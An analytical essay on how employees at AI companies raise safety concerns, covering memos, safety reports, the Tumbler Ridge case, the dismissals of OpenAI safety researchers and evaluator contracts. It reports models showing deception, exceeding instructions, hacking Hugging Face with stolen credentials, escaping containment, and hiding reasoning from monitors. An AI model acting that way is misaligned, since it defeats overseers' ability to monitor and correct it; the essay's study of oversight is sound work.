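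Gold notes that The Information had already reported, apparently in November, that staff feared the image tool could spread illegal material. If that date is right, the employees' warnings did not depend on hindsight, which can easily make people remember a vague worry as a clear warning.

Management acted only after the images had caused a public scandal. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission all opened investigations. X announced that it would block images of real people in revealing clothing where the law forbade them, and xAI advertised new safety jobs. Outside pressure is a more plausible cause of these changes than the earlier warnings, since managers had heard those warnings and launched the feature anyway.

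Three senior safety employees announced in December that they were leaving xAI. Neither Gold nor Siddiqui and colleagues established that the three employees left because of this dispute, and neither account describes retaliation against the people who gave the warnings.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI employees flagged a ChatGPT user who had been describing gun violence. Fortune (2026), relying on The Wall Street Journal's original report, says about a dozen of them debated whether to alert the police and made the decision themselves. The Standard, summarising the same report, says some employees thought the posts pointed to real violence and urged leaders to contact the authorities, but the leaders decided against it. The accounts differ on whether executives overruled an escalation or some employees lost an argument with their colleagues.

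OpenAI has confirmed the main facts. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the company banned the account that month but did not go to the police, because it had not identified the "imminent and credible risk" of serious physical harm that its rules required.

On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a school, and herself. Canadian police confirmed OpenAI had contacted them after the attack, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for the failure to alert police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. The employees have stayed anonymous,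 and whether they suffered any consequences is unknown.

The employees who wanted to call the police were right about this user. Judging whether OpenAI's threshold was wrong would also require knowing how many equally alarming accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone, since a lower threshold would send the police to some of them. But the company could have kept its threshold and still given dissenting employees a second opinion from someone who had not taken part in the first decision. That would have taken little effort, and in this case it might have saved lives.

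### Decisions that stopped or delayed a model

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch the following month. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. It also did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

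Formal tests were therefore the official reason for the cancellation. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) describes researchers raising concerns during the testing, but that may only mean they reported bad results. We don't know whether anyone senior wanted to release the model anyway. If someone did, employees won an argument with their own executives over a costly decision, which would be the best result for internal escalation at any AI company so far. If everyone agreed as soon as the results came in, the testing process worked and nobody had to escalate anything.

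OpenAI's training pauses that year had more obvious triggers. Its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Seetharaman reported that this prompted a two-week pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the pause to early evidence that the coming Astra model might be capable of critical cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule this out after internal evaluations, and that it paused activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

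A second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in network filtering and escaped from a restricted training environment, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

OpenAI's August account doesn't mention any objections from employees. They may well have argued for a pause, but their influence is unknown. Outside pressure is easier to see. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) linked the company's more cautious mood in September to viral warnings from former researchers, resignations and security disclosures. At a staff meeting around that time, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. OpenAI may also have had practical reasons to slow down,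 because it was so short of computing capacity that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In November, however, its spokesperson described delays to a recent model's pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The delays had allowed for more security, the spokesperson told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. It is unclear from the company's reported remarks how long the delays lasted or whether employees had asked for them.

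Employees' objections are more visible in the case of OpenAI's planned sexually explicit chatbot. The company halted the project indefinitely after staff and investors worried about risks to minors and unhealthy emotional dependence, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*, which summarises the Financial Times. Internal debate over whether to scrap the plan had already delayed it. OpenAI said it stopped because it wanted to do long-term research on how intimate chats affect people. Investors can be harder to ignore than employees, so it is unclear whether staff objections alone would have stopped the project.

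Separating tests from objections can also be misleading, because employees can argue over what to test, for how long and what result counts as a failure, and can win or lose those arguments months before a launch. AIWI describes a case from April 2025 in which anonymous insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. A shorter evaluation may miss problems, leaving no bad result for anyone to act on.

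OpenAI now argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If the company makes this a firm rule, an employee who doubts the evidence will be able to challenge a specific document before the company has spent the money on training.

### The staff debate of November 2026

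On 24 November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Multiple employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profits first.

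Researchers told Mills they were worried partly because the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning from human monitors or misrepresented it, which would undermine one of the main ways of catching bad behaviour.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed the company. Both spokespeople described what their companies could or might do, so their replies would not reassure an employee who doubts that executives will accept that harm.

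Some leaders have said similar things in public. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe, and Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. So the disagreement may be more about how much money and progress executives will give up to reduce the danger than about whether it exists.

Mills's article is good evidence of serious disagreement at both companies, but it doesn't show what share of employees hold these views, how many had raised them with an executive, or what answer they received. The sources spoke anonymously, weeks after OpenAI's October dismissals in a dispute over sharing information with outside evaluators.

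One proposal under debate is to keep the strongest models for internal use only. Employees' objections would then matter even more, because customers and independent researchers would have far fewer chances to find faults.

### Why quiet successes are undercounted

An internal complaint can succeed without leaving a public trace. Suppose the engineer who knows about the unfinished safety checks tells her manager, and he postpones the launch. Nobody resigns or calls a journalist, and the harm she feared never happens. The company has little reason to announce that it nearly released a model without finishing its tests, and she might breach her confidentiality agreement if she told anyone.

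Even when the public learns about a delay, it may not learn who argued for it. After The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the company confirmed it and said the reason was the model's behaviour in tests. A researcher who had spent months insisting on those tests would not appear in that explanation. Internal arguments tend to become public when a larger dispute exposes them, as with the memos OpenAI's board received before it dismissed Altman in 2023.

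The missing cases also include employees who gave up after one attempt, so we can't assume that most are successes. If 100 employees raised concerns, and managers fixed 60 of the problems, ignored 38 and drove two people to the press, newspapers would report two failures. They would report the same two failures if managers had fixed only ten of the problems and ignored 88. To tell these situations apart, outsiders would need the kind of figures that AIWI wants companies to publish.

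## Memos, private notes and safety reports as a record

Most warnings at AI companies leave some written trace, but how useful it is later depends a lot on why someone wrote it. An employee may write a memo to persuade a decision-maker, or keep a private log in case she has to prove what happened. Her company may also produce official documents, such as a risk report, which describes a model's dangers and the safeguards against them, or a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe.

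| Record | Who controls it | Who can read it | What makes it credible later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo to a decision-maker | The writer until she sends it, then the recipient and usually the company | The people she addressed, and anyone they forward it to | A date, a named recipient and original messages |
| Private log | The writer, unless she keeps it on company systems | Only the writer, until she shares it or a court demands it | Entries written on the day, about things she saw or heard herself |
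| Risk report or safety case | The company | Executives and directors; regulators and the public see what the company must release or chooses to | A fixed schedule, stated methods and review by someone outside the company |

If the engineer with the unfinished safety checks sends a dated memo that names the head of research as its recipient, he can't easily claim a year later that nobody told him. Her private log won't prove that he knew, but a lawyer will find it harder to argue that she wrote it to impress anyone.

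### Sutskever's memo to OpenAI's directors

The best-documented memo at any AI company is the one Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote about Sam Altman in 2023. Lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces much of his testimony. Sutskever was also a director when he wrote the memo, so he could reach the board far more easily than most staff.

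On the first page of his 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He had first talked to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, and either D'Angelo or all three had then asked him for screenshots to support what he was telling them. The memo gave the directors evidence for a concern they had already expressed to him.

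Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. They included her written review of Altman and text messages between him and Greg Brockman, the company's president. One section of the memo alleged "subtle retaliation" against Murati for giving Altman feedback.

Sutskever left Altman out because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions with the directors, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Worried about leaks, Sutskever sent the memo by a form of disappearing email, and he showed it to nobody else at OpenAI beforehand except, probably, Murati. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it did not seem feasible until several directors had left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman.

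The secrecy probably made the memo harder to check. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever which of the people named in it he had spoken to. He had written that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, based on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He had also written that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Murati had told him that too, and when Eddy asked why he hadn't checked with Brockman, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

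In one weak passage about safety, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go before the DSB, a board that reviewed models before release. By 2025 he could not say whether the model had gone through that review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had thought he knew at the time, but only "through secondhand knowledge". He told Eddy he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

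The memo still has some value because its screenshots were original messages, which don't depend on Sutskever's judgment of Murati. He had also suggested people for the directors to talk to, which is the right way to treat a second-hand claim, but he recalled no discussion with the other directors about following up. He thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. A few interviews might have alerted Altman, but it is hard to see how the directors could have defended their decision without them.

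The board removed Altman on 17 November 2023. Executives then told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless he returned, and employees revolted in his favour. Fortune (2025) described the week as chaotic. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever changed sides and signed a letter supporting Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman was back within days, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

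The memo helped change a decision at the highest level of the company, but the change lasted less than a week. The quality of the evidence was not the main reason it was so short-lived.

The executives argued that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, which is irrelevant to whether he had lied. Still, the employees who revolted had almost certainly not read the memo, and the directors had little they could safely show them.

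### What the trial did with the memo

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its nonprofit mission to enrich themselves. The memo was about something else, but Musk's lawyers could use it to attack Altman's honesty. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever told the court in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, and that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". He also disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion. He stood to lose money if the company suffered, so his confirmation of the memo is more believable than a rival's would be.

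Other witnesses filled some of the gaps that Eddy had exposed. In video testimony reported by Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Murati said that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Her testimony probably made the memo more credible than anything Sutskever could add, because she had been there. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the removal, but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Jurors also watched a former director describe a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). Altman rejected these descriptions and told the court he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

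OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors found, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their advisory verdict on 18 May. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, Fortune (2026) reported. Because the case was decided on timing, the trial established that Sutskever wrote the memo and who received it, but not whether its accusations were true.

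OpenAI's directors had looked into Altman's removal much earlier. A special committee hired a law firm, which interviewed Sutskever, and the investigation cleared Altman to return to the board in March 2024. Sutskever said he was too distant from the process to judge it.

### Private notes

A private journal can later be used against its writer. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) describes how Musk's lawyers confronted Brockman with a journal entry in which he had asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars. He had written it days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

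The private journal entry was damaging because Brockman wrote it soon after giving Musk an assurance. A journal is also more convincing than a statement prepared for court because its writer has no reader to impress. But people write down passing thoughts as well as plans, and one question in a journal doesn't prove that Brockman meant to break his word.

If an employee sues for retaliation, her employer's lawyers may read her entire log, including the entries where she was angry or wrong. She would do better to write down what people said and did than to guess at their motives. Where she keeps the log also matters, because copying company documents into a private file can cause legal trouble.

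Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, reportedly kept over 200 pages of notes while he worked at OpenAI. Tech Brew gives that page count and lists the notes, along with Sutskever's memos, among the documents behind a New Yorker investigation. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the investigation's reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, describing the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Both summaries rest on the same investigation, so they count as one source. They make it likely that the notes exist, but provide little evidence of the notes' accuracy.

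Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and leads one of its main competitors, so he has reason both to think badly of Altman and to publicise it. His notes might still be valuable if he wrote them at the time about meetings he attended. But two people can easily record the same dispute very differently. Sutskever's memo covered some disputes involving Amodei, relying at least partly on Murati's word, and Sutskever's view of them was unflattering to Amodei. Amodei's conditions included running all of OpenAI's research and having Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them, and thought he should have refused outright.

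Semafor reports that some directors saw the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted. It is unclear whether those directors had Amodei's notes or only Sutskever's memos, so there is no good evidence that the notes affected any decision while Amodei was at OpenAI.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on an OpenAI safety team, wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its key algorithms or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In an interview after leaving the company, cited in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said he had shared the memo with a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly found it helpful.

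A few weeks later, by his account, OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to board members. HR gave him a formal warning for doing so. He claims HR called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive, according to the blogger thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the reason was alleged leaking, citing a person with knowledge of the situation, but they could not establish what he was supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document, for feedback, about the safety and security measures needed on the way to more advanced AI. OpenAI alleged that the document contained sensitive information, which he denies. He also said, in remarks quoted by NDTV, that the company had made it explicit that the security memo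 was "a major reason" for firing him.

Both explanations could be true. If the memo had already annoyed OpenAI, the company might have treated Aschenbrenner's brainstorming document more harshly. OpenAI also dismissed another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaking at the same time, and he isn't known to have written to the board about security. That lends some support to the leaking explanation. But Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever, and he said that OpenAI questioned him about his team's loyalty and what he had done during the board crisis, so internal politics may have mattered as much as either document.

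The HR warning is the most important part of his story because he says he received it specifically for sharing the memo with the board. The public mostly has to rely on his account of this. If OpenAI put its reasons in writing, that warning would be much better evidence than anyone's later recollection.

Aschenbrenner's memo seems to have got the directors' attention. He said they pressed OpenAI's leaders about security, which made the leaders unhappy with him. It is not known whether the company improved its security as a result. Aschenbrenner lost his job after bypassing his managers and writing to the directors unasked, whereas Sutskever kept a stake worth billions and had written his memo because directors asked for his evidence.

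### Giving dissent a place in official reports

An official report could spare employees some of this risk, because they don't have to go over a manager's head to comment on a document the company must produce anyway. Developers in California and New York now have to describe how they manage the risks of using their own models internally, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The laws let the companies decide most of the contents. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common standard that goes further than the law requires.

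Under this proposal, each report would contain a safety case covering both a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and an insider who misuses or steals a model. For each danger, the company would examine whether the model or insider has the means to cause harm undetected, a motive to do so, and an opportunity.

Breaking the argument up like this helps someone who disagrees with it. Suppose the engineer's company argues that a new internal model is safe because it lacks the skill to evade monitoring. If she knows that the testers stopped halfway, she can challenge that claim, which an executive will find harder to dismiss than a complaint that the company is moving too fast.

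Three of the proposed standards would be especially useful to her. A company that leaves out a listed type of evidence would have to explain why, so it couldn't omit the unfinished tests without saying so. It would have to present the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusions. And if new evidence significantly invalidated the safety case, it would have to provide a comprehensive update within 14 days.

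If managers who want to use a model write the counterarguments in a safety report, they could pick an objection that is easy to answer, or paraphrase a good one badly. A company could largely prevent this by printing employees' unresolved objections in their own words, anonymously if they prefer, next to its replies. Directors would then see the disagreement without anyone having to send them a secret memo. The next quarterly report would show whether the company had dealt with the objections.

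Employees also need to be able to read the report before they can object to it, and secrecy will sometimes prevent this. Delaney and colleagues would let companies redact public summaries, and would put the material on insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators, since a thief could use it as a guide. This is sensible, but the evidence they recommend collecting on insiders includes records of security violations. An employee who shares a document to support a safety concern, as Aschenbrenner did, could therefore be listed in the company's report as a risk.

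Official reports can contain embarrassing facts. Delaney and colleagues cite Anthropic's risk update on its Mythos Preview model, in which the company acknowledged accidentally training the model against its own written reasoning and said it was uncertain how much this had affected that reasoning. The admission is significant because researchers rely on such reasoning to spot bad behaviour. The update doesn't show whether an employee had to press for the admission to be included.

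The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has separate sections on how the company prepares, redacts and publishes its risk reports, and on external review. In April, Anthropic had given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request an external review of a report and to approve the reviewers. This is a real check on management, but an employee who thinks a report is wrong would have to persuade the trustees to use it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's self-reporting.

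A report written after a model is in use mostly lets employees object to something that has already happened. Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it. The safety cases that OpenAI has proposed would come earlier, during training.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that companies also disclose how staff can report incidents involving internal models. They argue that disclosures create "a verifiable record" for judging a company's later claims and practices. The record would help employees too, because their case is much simpler when they can point to a published promise than when they have to prove that the company should have made one.

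### How courts and regulators get hold of records

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before the trial. This is how a memo sent by disappearing email became Exhibit 19 in Musk's case. But outsiders only see documents that somebody has requested. Sutskever had written a similar memo about Brockman. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, complained that he had never received it, Sutskever's lawyer replied that Musk's side had never requested it. She also told Sutskever not to answer some questions about who had copies.

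Such lawsuits are slow and expensive. Almost two years passed between Altman's removal and Sutskever's deposition. The people who sue also have their own aims. Musk owned a competing AI company, and his lawyers looked for whatever would hurt Altman rather than the documents that would best explain how OpenAI handled safety.

A regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission can demand documents, including safety records, directly from a company that it suspects of misleading consumers. An internal memo could matter a great deal in such an investigation if it contradicts what the company was telling customers. The employee who wrote it wouldn't have to leak it, because the company would have to hand it over. The public may wait a long time to see it, though, since the agency usually keeps such material confidential while it investigates.

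For an employee deciding what to write, these later uses are a poor substitute for reaching a reader who can act now. Sutskever's memo affected a decision because three directors wanted the evidence and he could vote with them, but the four of them could not make the decision last. Brockman's journal and Amodei's notes have so far only helped outsiders argue about the past. A good record can still protect its writer or inform a court, but it is unlikely to stop a release unless it reaches someone with the power to do so, early enough for that person to check the record.

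## Sharing information with outside evaluators: the OpenAI dismissals of 2026

An employee whose managers ignore her memo may be able to turn to an outside evaluator. AI companies increasingly bring in these evaluators, who need staff to explain what they are looking at. An employee who helps them is doing what the company asked, so she isn't a whistleblower, even though the information reaches people outside the company. The same is largely true of employees who negotiate safety commitments with staff at rival companies.

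Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that was partly about sharing information with outside evaluators. Their case is the best available evidence on how far an employee can rely on the company's permission, although most of the facts that would settle that question are still secret.

### Where permission runs out

Evaluators can learn things from employees that they can't learn from a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and norms as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does this kind of evaluation, but the argument seems right,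 since testing a finished model can't reveal, for example, that someone left a monitor switched off months earlier.

An evaluator's agreement with the company sets out which models and documents the evaluator may see, but that doesn't settle what a particular employee may tell it. Suppose the engineer with the unfinished safety checks is assigned to answer an evaluator's questions about test results. Handing over the results is part of her job. If she adds that the testers stopped halfway because a manager told them to, she may be giving the evaluator very useful information, but she may also be going beyond what anyone approved.

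OpenAI distinguishes between "raising concerns and revealing company trade secrets", but that doesn't help her much, because her remark could do both and the evaluator is neither a colleague nor a government agency.

Permission to share information is even harder to define when the recipient is a competitor. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers, was working on commitments between companies to keep AI reasoning readable. Researchers call a model monitorable if people or software can use its written reasoning to catch bad behaviour. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he wants to "prevent a race into unmonitorable architectures". A company that gives up a promising but unreadable design loses ground to rivals that adopt it, so the companies would have to commit together. But to agree on which designs to avoid, negotiators have to describe designs that are among their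 companies' most valuable secrets.

### From the Hugging Face investigation to the dismissals

After a swarm of OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR to investigate. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, got six days of access, which critics thought was too little. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical contact. METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

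Anthropic then promised to let evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. On 12 September, Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea" and said OpenAI would offer it too. Ten days later, OpenAI published the four areas and seven principles it wanted assessors to work to, and one of the principles gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

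At the end of September, Brockman signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on OpenAI's behalf. The accord set out four commitments for AI companies, including working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which suggests that nobody could enforce them in court.

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team, two days after Brockman signed the accord. The sharpest criticism of the company is based on this timing. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by AIWI's founder and two co-authors, accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. The contrast is embarrassing, but it isn't strong evidence of motive. OpenAI says it investigated before the dismissals, so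 the investigation probably began before the accord, and a company can consistently welcome evaluators while objecting to how an employee dealt with them.

On 8 October the researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, its Mission Advisory Council and the board's Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked the company to keep its promise to evaluators, avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI replied publicly the next day.

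### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

The researchers' own accounts of the dismissals describe three separate disputes, one of which involves no outsider. Early reports treated the dismissals as a single case about leaking to a safety organisation.

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The letter adds that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the investigation, and that he made every effort to follow them as they then stood.

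That defence is good but incomplete. As METR's contact, Korbak had permission to talk to METR, but not necessarily to tell it everything. "The way" he communicated could mean that he passed on a secret, that he merely used an unapproved channel, or that he was franker than his managers liked. OpenAI would have much better grounds for dismissing him for passing on a secret than for being too frank.

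Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". According to the letter, he coordinated his cross-company work with directors and senior executives, repeatedly checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three of them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

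Balesni's account should be the easiest to check, because the directors and executives know what he told them. If they knew whom he was talking to and what he was sending, OpenAI can hardly claim that he acted in secret. But the letter describes an "understanding" that senior people supported the work, which is weaker than approval of each document. An executive can favour an agreement with rivals without having seen the draft that Balesni sent to those rivals.

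Wang's dispute was about her access to an executive's email. She had permission to use the inbox for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. IT didn't remove it. The executive's messages appeared among her own with nothing to tell them apart, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's systems should still have her request to IT and her message to the executive, so the company can probably confirm or refute most of this.

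If Wang is right and this was all she did, dismissal looks far too harsh. But OpenAI hasn't accepted that this was all she did. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three employees, involving a number of violations, but didn't say publicly which of them had done what.

### OpenAI's answer and the missing evidence

CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not connect the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, which is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard in the meeting. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI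 objected to how he shared information and not to METR receiving it.

The public can read the researchers' letter and posts, OpenAI's short statements, and news reports based partly on unnamed sources, but not the investigation's findings, the rules the three allegedly broke, or the documents they allegedly mishandled. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Such information would be commercially sensitive, but this detail doesn't show who shared it or with whom.

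The most important disagreement is about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the researchers say the company was writing them as it went along and that conduct it had considered normal a month earlier had become grounds for dismissal. OpenAI could do much to settle this by publishing the relevant rule and the date it took effect, which wouldn't reveal any trade secrets.

Rumours have spread about the dismissals. On 1 September, The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. The researchers deny having been the source and point out that the article undermined their own work on cross-company limits. This is plausible, since executives are less likely to approve talks with rivals just after a leak, but there is no published accusation to compare their denial with.

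Some OpenAI employees were also circulating an allegation about "a shared board-level memo". The researchers wrote that nobody at the company had raised it with them, so they had no chance to respond to "what we believe is a mistaken assumption". The memo's author, contents and supposed recipients are unknown. If the allegation played a part in the decision, OpenAI dismissed people over something it had never asked them about, which would be a serious flaw in a thorough investigation. For now it is only a rumour, and the researchers' letter is the main evidence that the rumour exists.

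### Why the word "whistleblower" fits badly

Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers" and that he would demand transparency from the company. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organisation LawAI, said that the law generally protects whistleblowers in California when they go to the government or report within their company, but that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations. He thinks there probably shouldn't be one, though he added that this doesn't make the dismissals right.

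Korbak and Balesni's own defence doesn't sound much like whistleblowing either. They argue that their employer agreed to the disclosure, whereas a whistleblower typically argues that she was right to disclose something whether or not her employer agreed. If the company later disputes what it permitted, an employee who relies on its agreement may have less legal protection than a colleague who went straight to a regulator without telling anyone.

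It is unclear whether any of the three oversight bodies answered the letter, and the researchers aren't known to have sued.

### The evaluator contracts of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations that would examine the company's safety work from the inside. The table draws on Transluce's account of its own contract and, for the others, on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

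| Assessor | What it examines | Main known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, is agreed in outline |
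| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment; no published results on internal-only models |

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, which got one of the more ambitious assignments. The evidence better supports their other fear, that evaluators would get much narrower access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

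For employees, the new rules on contact with assessors matter most. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the arrangement with Apollo, under which OpenAI approves certain employees in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

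Suppose the engineer with the unfinished safety checks wants to tell Apollo about them. If she isn't on the approved list, OpenAI will find out that she made contact before she has explained anything, so this route is nearly useless to someone who needs anonymity. If she is on the list, she can tell the assessors that the testers stopped halfway, but they can't publish that on her word alone. They can look for the test logs or ask OpenAI to confirm her account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report's conclusions.

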